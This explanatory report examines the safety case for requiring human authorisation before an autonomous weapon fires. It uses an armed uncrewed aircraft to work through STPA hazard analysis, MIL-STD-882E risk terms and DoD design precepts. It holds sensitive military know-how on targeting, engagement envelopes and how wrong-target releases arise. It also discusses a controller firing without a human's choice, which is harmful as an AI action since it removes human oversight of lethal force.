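# Human authorisation before autonomous weapons fire: the safety case

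## Weapon release, human roles and safety cases

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The US military uses this definition, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a version that also covers weapons under an operator's supervision. The controller is the software that decides on and commands the weapon system's actions. The operator is the human who commands or supervises the weapon system.

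Weapon release is the irreversible act of firing, launching or dropping a weapon. Designers can make the controller wait for authorisation, an explicit human command without which the weapon cannot fire, or let the controller fire by itself while a human watches and can stop it. This choice affects two kinds of error. A wrong-target release is a release against a person or object that the operator did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack. An out-of-range release is one against a target outside the engagement envelope, which is the set of distances, angles, speeds and areas within which the weapon can reach its target safely and as intended.

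### One engagement, step by step

Consider an armed uncrewed aircraft patrolling above a road. Its controller flies the route, searches the ground with a camera and proposes to attack a vehicle it has classified as a mobile rocket launcher. The operator sits at a station several hundred kilometres away and sees only the video, map position, classification and attack request sent over the radio link. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, covers aircraft like this one because it applies to armed platforms under remote operation.

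The attack runs through nine steps.

| Step | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The camera picks up a moving object | Limit the search area beforehand, or point the camera elsewhere |
| Track | The controller follows the object from frame to frame | Check that the track has not jumped to another vehicle |
| Identify | The controller classifies the object as a rocket launcher | Compare the classification with the video and other reports |
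| Select | The controller picks the vehicle as its proposed target | Reject it or choose another |
| Authorise | The request to attack reaches the station | Command the attack, refuse it, or leave it unanswered |
| Arm | The missile's safety devices move to the firing condition | Withhold arming or reverse it |
| Release | The missile leaves the aircraft | Cancel up to the last moment; afterwards nobody can call the shot back |
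| Guide | The missile steers towards the vehicle | Abort, if the missile has that function |
| Assess | The camera shows the result | Judge the damage and decide about a second attack |

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) divides a mission into coarser phases: initialisation, launch, search, identification and target engagement. The finer division helps because authorisation and release happen at different times. In the seconds between them, the track can jump from the launcher to a bus, so that the operator's approval applies to the wrong vehicle. The launcher can also drive out of the envelope, so that the weapon is released out of range even though the operator was right about the target.

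Correction may still be possible after a missile is released, but only if the missile can abort. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists a pre-planned abort after launch among the features that the Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to cover.

The 2021 guide defines a "deterministic checkpoint" as a point at which a control entity reviews what the software plans to do, then approves it or intervenes. The control entity may be a human or another piece of software, so approval does not always come from a human. For firing, however, the guide states a preference for human command, and one of its examples gives AI no control over engaging or firing.

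### What happens when the human says nothing

Suppose the controller's request arrives at the station and nobody answers. With a human in the loop, the aircraft holds fire. With a human on the loop, it fires when the time for a veto runs out. With a human out of the loop, the controller sends no request, and the aircraft fires without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It describes human-on-the-loop weapons as ones whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy. Checking what a system does by default when its operator does not respond is a more precise test than relying on a general description of the human's role.

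A weapon may receive no response because the operator is unsure, busy with another aircraft or asleep, because an enemy has jammed the link, or because the screen has failed. In all these cases, a human-in-the-loop design holds fire and a human-on-the-loop design shoots. If the target is a vehicle on a road, holding fire usually means a missed opportunity. If it is a missile about to hit a ship, holding fire may mean losing the ship, and a person may not have enough time to respond. Holding fire is therefore not always the safer default.

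### One authorisation, many shots

The test is easy to apply when the human approves each shot, but official US usage of "in the loop" is much broader. The Congressional Research Service explains that the category includes weapons that engage "specific target groups" chosen by an operator, as well as fire-and-forget missiles. Under the Department of Defense guide, the operator can approve a set of targets in advance, and even the launch of the vehicle can count as authorisation to fire.

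Suppose that at noon the operator authorises the aircraft to attack any rocket launcher in a certain valley until two o'clock. At half past one the controller classifies a timber lorry as a launcher and fires. Nobody at the station intervenes between the authorisation and the strike. The aircraft is labelled as having a human in the loop, but when it fires it has a human on the loop at best. If the operator has no live picture, there is no human check at all.

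The operator decided at noon that launchers in that valley were proper targets, but only the controller determined whether the lorry was a launcher. Authorising a class of targets sets the rule for selection but leaves identification to the machine, and a wrong-target release is likely to begin at that step.

So the breadth of an authorisation matters as much as its existence. The scene has far more time to change when an operator approves a whole valley for two hours than when they approve one vehicle for the next thirty seconds. The guide recommends that approvals carry an expiry time suited to the mission, and that the weapon should not attack anything an operator has not already selected when communications fail. The aircraft could still attack whatever the operator selected before the link went down.

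An operator can also approve every shot without exercising much judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little judgement, if any. The delegation concluded that human judgement can also enter through automation. Firlej and Taeihagh accordingly separate direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. The delegation was right that a button press is weak evidence of judgement, but removing the approval step would not necessarily make the weapon safer. Only experiments and field records can establish how often operators approve strikes by reflex.

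Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) finds that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that the narrower terms are routinely confused. For any particular weapon, what the human approved and how long before the shot are more informative than these labels.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

Safety engineers define their terms more consistently. The main US source is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and safety is freedom from the conditions that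 can cause such harm.

For the aircraft, the hazard exists as soon as the controller mistakes a lorry for a launcher while a missile is ready to fire. The mishap occurs when the missile hits the lorry. If the lorry disappears behind a hill and the request lapses, the hazard has occurred without a mishap. Analysts search for hazards in several ways, including STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which they identify when each command would be unsafe.

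Weapons exist to do damage, so only unintentional harm counts as a mishap. The death of a launcher crew whom the operator meant to attack does not. The Department of Defense guide calls "weapons armed" a safe state during an engagement, "except to the enemy". Its five example mishaps include firing on unintended targets and inadvertent firing. Out-of-range release is not listed separately and fits better as a hazard, because a missile that runs out of energy may fall in an empty field or on a house.

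The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E was meant to protect personnel, defence systems, infrastructure, property and the environment. According to Hales, a change of 27 September 2023 added civilian harm, so the standard explicitly covers the family in a misidentified car. The amended standard was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force referred to it in a safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026). It may eventually be replaced, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group found 62 gaps in it.

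MIL-STD-882E grades severity in four categories, and the highest, "Catastrophic", covers any mishap that could kill even one person. Probability runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A Catastrophic mishap at the Improbable level is still a Medium risk. Only eliminating the hazard lowers the risk further, and the standard does not allow doctrine, training or warnings to be used to reach the eliminated level.

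### Where a human check ranks among safety measures

MIL-STD-882E lists five kinds of measure for dealing with a hazard that engineers have found, from most to least effective. The examples here apply them to the aircraft.

1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design. Send an unarmed aircraft to watch the road.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less severe or less probable. Fit a smaller warhead.
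3. Add engineered features or devices. Fit an interlock, a mechanism that blocks release until set conditions hold, and make one condition that the vehicle is inside the engagement envelope.
4. Provide warning devices. Sound an alarm at the station when the controller's classification becomes doubtful.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Train operators to check a second source before they approve.

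Human authorisation does not appear by name in this order, so its rank is a matter of interpretation. The most natural reading divides it between two levels. An interlock that keeps the firing circuit open until the operator's command arrives is an engineered feature, which belongs on the third level. The operator's scrutiny of the target depends on procedure and training, which belong on the fifth. The interlock can ensure that somebody gave a command, but it does not affect whether the command was right.

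A veto ranks lower than authorisation because it consists of a warning and a procedure, plus a stop control that has no effect unless somebody uses it in time. This is a modest reason to prefer authorisation. However, for Catastrophic and Critical mishaps (the two highest categories), the Department of Defense standard advises against relying on fifth-level measures alone, so an operator's visual check should not be the only defence against a wrong-target release. An interlock tied to the range calculation probably does more to prevent an out-of-range release than a person reading the same number from a screen.

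The standard handles software separately, because engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of a software function from past data as they can for hardware. It ranks software by how much control it has over hazardous hardware, and sets the amount of checking to match:

- "Autonomous" software leaves no possibility of a planned, safe intervention.
- "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This is close to a human on the loop, although Directive 3000.09 uses the same word for a human in the loop.
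- "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that a control entity must complete, and has independent backups for each hazardous condition.

Where a mishap could kill, the standard requires the same scrutiny of autonomous and semi-autonomous software, including code analysis. For redundant fault tolerant software, it drops the code analysis but still requires analysis of the requirements, architecture and design, along with in-depth safety testing. If the human roles map onto the categories in this way, a veto does not reduce the checking the software needs, while a required command with proper backups reduces it slightly.

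### The safety case

Engineers write a safety case to show that a system's safety measures are enough, because a list of the measures can't establish this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The evidence can come from tests, analysis, service history and expert judgement. It has to show that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements were the right ones, and that the remaining risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

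The words about application and environment matter because an argument that the aircraft is safe above an empty desert does little to support using it above a town, where lorries far outnumber launchers.

When a project has to go ahead with incomplete safety information, officials attach limits to the system's use. Under the UK Ministry of Defence procedure, they should consider how to enforce those limits and whether the limits create hazards of their own. A rule that the operator must approve every shot could enter a safety case as one of these limits. Officials would then need to consider what will stop the aircraft firing without approval and who is in danger while it waits.

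For the aircraft above the road, the central claim would be that no missile leaves the rail unless the operator has commanded an attack on that particular vehicle and the vehicle is inside the envelope at the moment of release. The evidence would have to cover the radio link, the interlock, the range calculation and the operator, who may have a few seconds of video to tell a launcher from a lorry.

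## Hazard analysis of wrong-target and out-of-range release

The Department of Defense guide to unmanned-system safety lists five example mishaps, which project managers can use to find the areas that matter most for their own system:

1. unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance
2. inadvertent firing or release of weapons
3. firing upon unintended targets
4. damage to the system from its own weapon
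5. vehicle collision

The guide also names factors that can lead to such mishaps, including lost communications, poor awareness of the situation, "erroneous firing" and "erroneous target discrimination". Greater autonomy adds others. Real mission data may differ from the training data, or the system may accept an enemy's commands.

A list like this helps an engineer see what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish what to require. Preventing fire on an unintended target might require a better camera, a narrower search area, human approval or all of these. For "do not release without a human command" to count as a safety requirement, an analyst should be able to derive it from the harm and show what else is needed to prevent that harm.

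### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA is one method for analysing these hazards. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure (who commands what, and on what information), identifies commands that would be unsafe, and works out how each could come about. Older methods mostly cover accidents caused by broken parts, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

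Leveson and Thomas give the example of Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the designers had written the software to substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. No part had failed, and a human had commanded the release.

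In STPA a loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. MIL-STD-882E uses the term more broadly, so a controller mistaking a lorry for a launcher counts as a hazard. In STPA that mistake is a cause, and the hazard is a missile flying towards the lorry. Leveson and Thomas advise against using words such as "unintended" and "accidental" to describe a hazard, because they are ambiguous. An analyst who started from "unintended targets" would have to specify whose intention counts.

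The armed aircraft above the road can serve as an illustration, with invented details. Its losses include death or injury among people whom the operator did not mean to attack or may not lawfully attack, damage to their property, the loss of the aircraft, and deaths among people whom the aircraft should have protected from rocket fire. Three hazards lead to these losses:

- Wrong target: a missile is in flight towards a person or object that the operator did not choose or may not lawfully attack.
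- Out of reach: a missile is in flight that cannot reach its target safely and as intended.
- Missed threat: a rocket launcher that the operator has decided to attack stays in action while people are within its range.

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. No missile may fly towards anything the operator has not chosen or may not lawfully attack, no missile may fly if it cannot reach its target safely, and the aircraft must attack a chosen launcher before the launcher fires. None of these constraints includes a human command. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to name a solution at this stage, because they may then overlook a better one, so any requirement for authorisation must come from the later steps.

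### Who commands what

The aircraft's control structure has the operator at the top, the controller in the middle and the missile at the bottom. The operator sets the search area, chooses targets and can call off an attack. The controller arms the missile, gives it the target's position, releases it and may send steering updates afterwards. The missile reports its condition back to the controller, which sends the operator video, a map position and a classification.

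Every controller in a control diagram, human or machine, acts on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. An accident can start when that picture stops matching the world. The operator's picture comes entirely through the machine controller. If the machine is following the wrong vehicle, the camera points at that vehicle and the on-screen label marks it as the target. The operator can look for inconsistencies in this evidence but has no independent view of the road.

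Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, found a related gap in a real system. They used the method before test flights of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that neural networks flew for the first time in July 2023. The analysts treated the neural network as a black box that might do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it could cope. They reported three main findings:

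- The limiters capped the size of each flight command, but could not stop unsafe combinations of commands or oscillations that grew over time.
- The automatic cut-off had altitude and airspeed bounds that testers could not easily change, so they could not try it out without approaching the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control.

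The study was about flying, but its last finding also applies to weapons release. An operator who cannot tell what the controller is doing is poorly placed to judge whether to approve what it proposes.

### The release command under four headings

The analyst next considers how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Here is an illustrative analysis of the command that releases the missile.

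| STPA heading | Unsafe release command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller withholds release although the operator has decided to attack a launcher that is within reach and about to fire | Missed threat |
| Given | The controller releases while it is tracking a bus instead of the chosen launcher | Wrong target |
| Given | The controller releases at a launcher whose crew are surrendering | Wrong target |
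| Given | The controller releases at a launcher too far away for the missile to reach | Out of reach |
| Mistimed or out of order | The controller releases before the operator has settled on a target, or after they have changed their mind | Wrong target |
| Mistimed or out of order | The controller releases before the missile has received the target's position | Out of reach |
| Mistimed or out of order | The controller releases after the launcher has driven away or fired its rockets | Out of reach, missed threat |
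| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to release, which is a single command; steering updates can stop before the missile arrives, and arming can outlast the decision to attack | Out of reach, wrong target |

Leveson and Thomas say the four headings provably cover every type of unsafe command. They apply the duration heading only to commands that last for some time, such as braking. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe command even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

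The requirement for a human command follows from the entries about the operator's choice. To avoid releasing at something the operator has not chosen, the controller needs a record of what the operator has chosen. The camera cannot supply this, however good the classification software is, because the choice is a fact about the operator. The controller therefore has to wait for a message from the operator.

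This argument also counts against relying on a veto, because the controller cannot determine the operator's choice from silence. But the argument does not establish how narrow or recent the choice must be, so the problem of broad approvals remains.

The US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess its ballistic missile defence system. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) demonstrates the method on a fictional interceptor. It analyses the "fire enable" command, which allows the launch station to accept launch orders. Giving this command wrongly or too early could contribute to an inadvertent launch. If "fire enable" and "fire disable" arrived in the wrong order, the station could remain able to launch when nobody intended it to.

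Pereira and colleagues then found two ways the fictional system could send this command wrongly. In normal use, the system sends "fire enable" when an operator enters a "weapons free" command and at least one track is active. The requirement for an active track works as an interlock, but operators could switch off all the rules that make a track inactive. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an operator who entered "weapons free" by mistake would enable firing with no threat in the sky. The second way was that, for a short time after a switch from simulated to live interceptors, a command meant for a test could reach a live launch station.

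Neither path required a component to fail. With the old tracks, a human had given the system its command, and the interlock that should have caught the mistake was using stale data.

### How a missile comes to fly at the wrong target

For the aircraft above the road, misidentification is the most obvious cause of a wrong-target release. The controller classifies a timber lorry as a launcher, perhaps because its training images showed few lorries with long loads. Requiring a human command helps only if the operator recognises the lorry. If the video is poor, the operator may have little evidence apart from the classification.

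A track can also swap between two objects. Suppose the launcher passes a bus under a railway bridge. The controller loses both vehicles for two seconds and attaches the launcher's track number to the bus when they come out. If the operator approved "track 7" before the bridge, the approval now applies to the bus, even though the operator identified the launcher correctly and made a reasonable decision, and the controller is attacking the track it has permission to attack. The resulting constraint is that an approval must lapse when the controller loses the vehicle and stay lapsed until the operator has looked again.

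Stale data can have the same effect without any confusion between vehicles. The position may come from a report that is twenty minutes old, or the video may reach the station several seconds late. Meanwhile, the crew may have left the launcher and a family's car may have stopped beside it. The operator cannot allow for this unless the screen displays the age of the data. Even then, the controller can measure that age more reliably than a person can.

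An operator can also mistype the target's position. If they enter a grid reference in steps of ten metres and type 4385 instead of 4835, the aim point moves by 450 steps, or four and a half kilometres. Asking the same operator to approve the attack adds little protection if they see only the number they have just typed. They would have a much better chance of noticing the error if the live video showed a marker at the typed position, or if a second person entered the position separately.

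### How a missile comes to fall short

Range, unlike identity, is a matter of measurement, but a moving target complicates it. Suppose the missile can fly 8,000 metres at an average of 300 metres per second, and the launcher is driving directly away at 15 metres per second. Leaving aside the aircraft's own movement, a missile released R metres from the launcher has to fly R × 300 / (300 − 15) metres to reach it. The missile can therefore reach the launcher only if R is no more than 7,600.

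Suppose an operator approves an attack on a launcher that is 7,500 metres away and moving away. The shot is good at that moment, but the launcher needs less than seven seconds to cover the next 100 metres. If the missile leaves ten seconds after approval, the launcher is 7,650 metres away, and the missile comes down about 50 metres behind it. An interlock that only checked whether the target was closer than 8,000 metres would have allowed this shot, and an operator reading the distance from a screen probably would have too.

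Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in flight control. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, they used STPA to plan a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, with a human safety pilot aboard, into formation with a crewed leader. An independent monitor would replace the network's command whenever that command risked causing a collision or taking the aircraft out of the permitted area.

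Hobbs and colleagues point out that a wingman can be at a safe distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft in states from which it can remain safe, which is a stricter test than being safe now. Among the commands that satisfy the safety constraints, it chooses the command u closest to the network's command, u_des, by minimising ‖u_des − u‖². A monitor for weapon release would need the same forward-looking test, but it could only allow or block the release, because there is no slightly safer version of a shot to substitute.

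Even a forward-looking calculation depends on its inputs. An aircraft 3,000 metres above flat ground might calculate the distance to a launcher from the downward angle of its camera. At 21 degrees, the launcher is about 7,815 metres away horizontally. If the camera reports 22 degrees, the calculated distance is about 7,425 metres, so a one-degree error can make an out-of-range launcher appear well within range. Jammed satellite navigation could cause a similar error by making the aircraft's estimate of its own position wrong.

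A wrong weapon profile is harder to notice. Suppose the ground crew load an older missile that can fly only 6,000 metres, while the software still holds the figures for the newer one. The controller can then calculate that a target beyond 6,000 metres is within range, and the interlock will not block the release because it uses the same table. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards. The operator's screen would probably use the same table.

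A missile that falls short lands somewhere along the line between the aircraft and the launcher, and the operator has probably examined only the area around the launcher. The warhead may explode in a house by the road, or it may fail to explode and lie there until somebody finds it. A missile that loses guidance can leave that line and land anywhere its remaining speed can carry it. If the aircraft fires from too close, the missile may have no room to steer and its fragments may hit the aircraft, which is the "self-damage" mishap in the Department of Defense list. In all these cases the launcher is likely to survive, and its crew may learn that they are under attack.

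### Which constraints need a human

The analyst derives a more specific constraint from each cause, then decides which person or system must enforce it. Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) follow this order for aircraft in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*. They use STPA to derive the responsibilities that safe operation requires, and only then compare ways of dividing them between pilot and automation. An illustrative division for the release command follows.

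| Constraint on release | What the operator's command contributes | What else the constraint needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the vehicle the operator chose | The choice itself, which no sensor can supply | A link between the approval and that vehicle, which lapses if tracking breaks |
| Only while the attack remains lawful | Judgement about bystanders, surrender and the purpose of the attack | Recent video, and enough time to study it |
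| Only on fresh data | Little, unless the screen displays the age of the data | An automatic age limit |
| Only at the position the operator meant | Little, if the operator made the typing error | A marker on the video, or separate entry by a second person |
| Only if the missile can reach the target | Little | An interlock that predicts where the missile and target will meet |
| Only with the right weapon profile | Little | An automatic comparison with the identity that the missile reports |
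| Promptly, once the operator has decided | Some delay | An alarm for urgent requests |

The human command is most useful against the hazards in the first two rows. A classifier may not reliably distinguish a launcher whose crew are surrendering from one whose crew are preparing to fire, and whether an attack is still worthwhile may depend on things that no sensor on the aircraft records. People can weigh such matters, but experiments are needed to establish how well they do so under time pressure.

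The case for an interlock is stronger for out-of-range release. The range calculation involves several changing quantities, the result can be out of date within seconds, and a computer can repeat the calculation up to the moment of release. Asking the operator to confirm the range as well would add to their work and probably catch few errors. Human authorisation alone would therefore do little to prevent out-of-range release. The interlock needs a data source separate from the controller's, or it will repeat the controller's mistakes.

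### When the aircraft should have fired

Pereira and colleagues concluded that a missing "fire enable" command was not a safety problem for their interceptor, because they were examining the hazard of inadvertent launch and the interceptor could not launch without the command. They noted that a missing command might still be a concern for the mission. If the analyst counts deaths from incoming missiles as losses, a missing command becomes one of the most serious entries in the table. The initial choice of losses can therefore determine whether waiting for a human appears harmless.

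Authorisation adds a command to the control structure, and this command can go wrong in its own right. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, studied one operator who approves or rejects plans that automation draws up for several uncrewed aircraft. They identified 130 causal scenarios, from which they drew 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for designers to answer. The examples they describe in detail concern approvals that come too late:

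- A request was not urgent when it reached the operator but became urgent afterwards, and nothing on the display alerted them.
- The automation revised its plan so often that the operator could never finish checking one version before the next arrived.
- The plan went out of date between approval and execution, for example because the operator had approved it far in advance or because interference delayed the command.

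The scenarios for these plans also apply readily to decisions to fire. The first two could leave a launcher in action, and the last could send a missile at a vehicle that has moved or is no longer a proper target. Johnson and colleagues recommend an alert when a task becomes urgent. They also ask who should check that an approved command is still appropriate if time passes before execution. For a missile, the reasonable answer is for the controller to check range and tracking continuously, and return the decision to the operator when either check fails.

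Adding aircraft makes late approval more likely. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one person can directly control four or five vehicles, or supervise about twelve. If several aircraft send attack requests at the same time, some requests will have to wait.

If the operator does not answer a request, the system can miss a threat under authorisation or take a bad shot under a veto. STPA classes both failures as unsafe but has no way to rank them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a reason to worry more about the wrong target, which is that a failure of this kind could have far greater consequences if the weapon has no human in the loop. In the running example, a controller that mistakes timber lorries for launchers could attack one after another until somebody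 noticed. If each shot needed approval, the operator would have a chance to stop the error every time. This reasoning is persuasive for an aircraft over a civilian road but weaker for a ship under missile attack.

### Teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft

So far the example has had one operator and one aircraft. Air forces also want uncrewed wingmen to fly alongside crewed fighters, which raises the question of who has authority over a shot when several people and machines could command it. Robertson applied STPA to such a team in a 2019 MIT master's thesis, *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*. Robertson argued that earlier analyses had concentrated on the reliability of components and so paid too little attention to interactions between them.

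Later researchers extended the method to cover coordination. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, used a version called STPA-Coord to analyse an AI wingman on an air dominance mission, producing 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, and 83 design considerations. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed another version, STPA-Teaming, for finding unsafe combinations of commands. These can arise from gaps, overlaps, transfers or mismatches in authority. Suppose two armed aircraft are tracking the launcher and the operator authorises an attack on it without specifying which should fire. Even though the authorisation itself is correct, both may fire, or each may leave the shot to the other.

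Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment observed some confusion about authority on a course where operators managed up to three reconnaissance drones. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) combines these observations with STPA-Coordination. Trainees alternated between running the mission and handling the vehicles, and sometimes misjudged whether a colleague's message was a command or a suggestion. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, so they missed cues or responded late. They were also unsure which sensor tasks the drones would prioritise. The drones did not fire weapons, and the analysis drew on a small number of sessions. Still, an armed system would have a serious flaw if its crew could mistake a comment for an authorisation.

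*Operationalizing Meaningful Human Control in MUM-T*, which Vasiliadis and Dokas presented at an MIT workshop in March 2026, directly addresses "meaningful human control", or control that is more than nominal. It describes simulated air missions with formations of up to eight aircraft. A human commanded each mission, AI systems led some of the smaller groups, and uncrewed wingmen followed. In one variant, the human commander was incapacitated and an AI deputy was available. Vasiliadis and Dokas rated the risk of the missions with both the usual military procedure and an extended procedure that draws on STPA.

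| Risk rating | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Low (green) | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Medium (amber) | 29.2% | 42.6% |
| High (red) | 12.5% | 25.0% |

About a quarter of the missions lost their green rating, and Vasiliadis and Dokas call these cases "False Green". This makes it plausible that ordinary risk forms do not capture friction between people and AI systems. However, the result only compares two sets of ratings. The procedure that rated more missions as dangerous is more cautious, but only a comparison with actual outcomes could show that it is more accurate. The ratings also apply to whole missions, so they cannot be used to decide whether a human should approve each shot.

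These studies provide more evidence about the conditions for a good approval than about weapon release itself. Pereira and colleagues deal with a launch directly, but their interceptor is fictional. An analyst has to repeat the work on a real weapon's control structure to apply the findings on attention, authority and stale plans to that weapon.

### Limits of the method

STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Leveson and Thomas present this as deliberate, because analysts should examine the worst case and not discount an unsafe command on the grounds that somebody would probably catch it in time. This rule is good for finding requirements, because it stops engineers from dismissing a track swap as too rare to consider, but it is less helpful when they have to choose between safeguards. The analysis of the aircraft cannot establish whether the wrong-target releases that operators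 prevent would outnumber the missed threats they cause, because that depends on error rates that have to come from other sources. The military standard also grades each risk partly by its probability, so engineers cannot assign that grade from an STPA table alone.

The results also depend on the analysts. The four headings give them a finite list of questions about each command, and Pereira and colleagues regard an assessment as complete once the analysts have examined every command. There is no comparable finite list of causes for an unsafe command. Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a crewed and uncrewed team that others had already analysed, and found causal factors that the earlier hazard analysis had missed. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything the others did and more. However, Leveson developed STPA, and it may still miss some scenarios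 even if it finds more than other methods.

Bowers and Thomas spent eleven days over three sessions analysing the XQ-58A. They recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with the test team, operators and system specialists taking part. Some of the problems they found needed makeshift fixes because the design was already settled, so they advise engineers to start the analysis during design.

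The human part of the analysis may be the least developed. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, concluded that STPA needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and extended it to cover human factors and organisational influences. This need for guidance affects authorisation more than most safeguards. An analyst can easily write "the operator approves the attack without noticing that the track has moved to the bus", but to turn that into a useful requirement, they must work out why the operator failed to notice. The cause could be the video, the workload, the training or a long run of correct classifications that led the operator to trust the machine.

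## Design requirements for arming, authorisation and firing

A human command protects people only if the weapon cannot fire without it and the operator's decision still fits the situation when the weapon fires. Engineers have to design for both conditions. The 2021 Department of Defense guide contains 36 safety precepts for unmanned systems: nine for programme managers, twelve for operation (OSP-1 to OSP-12) and fifteen for design (DSP-1 to DSP-15). The table lists the eight that relate most directly to firing, and its right-hand column gives examples of failures involving the armed aircraft above the road.

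| Precept | Recommendation | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-8 | Fire only with human consent, or with a control entity's consent under criteria that the operator has set or verified | The controller fires because its classifier is confident |
| DSP-2 | Carry out only valid commands, and only from the control entity | A second ground station takes over the aircraft |
| DSP-4 | Prevent unintended release or firing | An electrical short ignites the rocket motor |
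| DSP-6 | Minimise the chance of firing on friendly forces or an unintended target group | The aircraft attacks a friendly convoy |
| DSP-8 | Provide an abort function that puts the system in a safe state | The operator notices a bus after commanding the attack |
| DSP-10 | Minimise single faults and common causes that create high or serious risks | One software fault both arms and fires the missile |
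| DSP-11 | Move to a preconfigured safe state after a safety-significant failure | The radio link drops just after the fire command |
| DSP-14 | Let autonomy select and engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined | The controller finds a new "launcher" and attacks it |

### Human consent and software consent

The precepts are guidance whose stated purpose is to influence designs without dictating them. A programme may depart from one if it records its engineering reasons, and the official who accepts risk for the programme should then review and approve any resulting risk. The guide therefore cannot establish that a particular US weapon has any of these features. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.69* (2014) makes it policy for the services' weapon safety boards to review joint weapons together.

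OSP-8 is also weaker than a rule that a human must approve every shot. It lets software give consent if the operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand, although the 2021 guide states a preference for human command. The example criteria are a location, a time, an event and a successful change of state, none of which identifies a target. The two-hour permission for a whole valley, described earlier, would therefore satisfy OSP-8.

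DSP-14 closes part of this gap. The human must have predefined the target, either individually or as a specific group, and should validate any target the software selects before the weapon engages it. The guide has stricter rules for human targets. A classification algorithm may recommend them, but the operator must make the final decision on each recommendation, and any exception needs senior-level review. These passages are based on the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon replaced in 2023.

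The guide also rules out AI control of firing circuits, bomb racks and similar equipment, which seems to conflict with software consent. The passages are consistent if the consenting software is conventional code that tests fixed criteria and AI only searches and recommends, but the guide does not state this.

### Separate messages to arm and fire

DSP-4 recommends that firing a weapon require at least two independent, unique and validated messages, each resulting from a separate action by the control entity. One message arms the weapon and the other fires it. The system should determine the order in which the control entity issued them, and act only if the arm message came first. On the example aircraft, the operator might lift a guarded switch to send "arm missile 2" and then pull a trigger to send "fire missile 2".

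Requiring two actions prevents an accidental press of one button from launching a missile. Checking that arming comes before firing stops a stray fire message from taking effect on an unarmed weapon. Each weapon or platform should also have its own identifier and respond only to arming and firing commands that carry it. In the Navy accident described earlier, the live missile would then have ignored the message meant for the dummy, provided the software could not rewrite the identifier.

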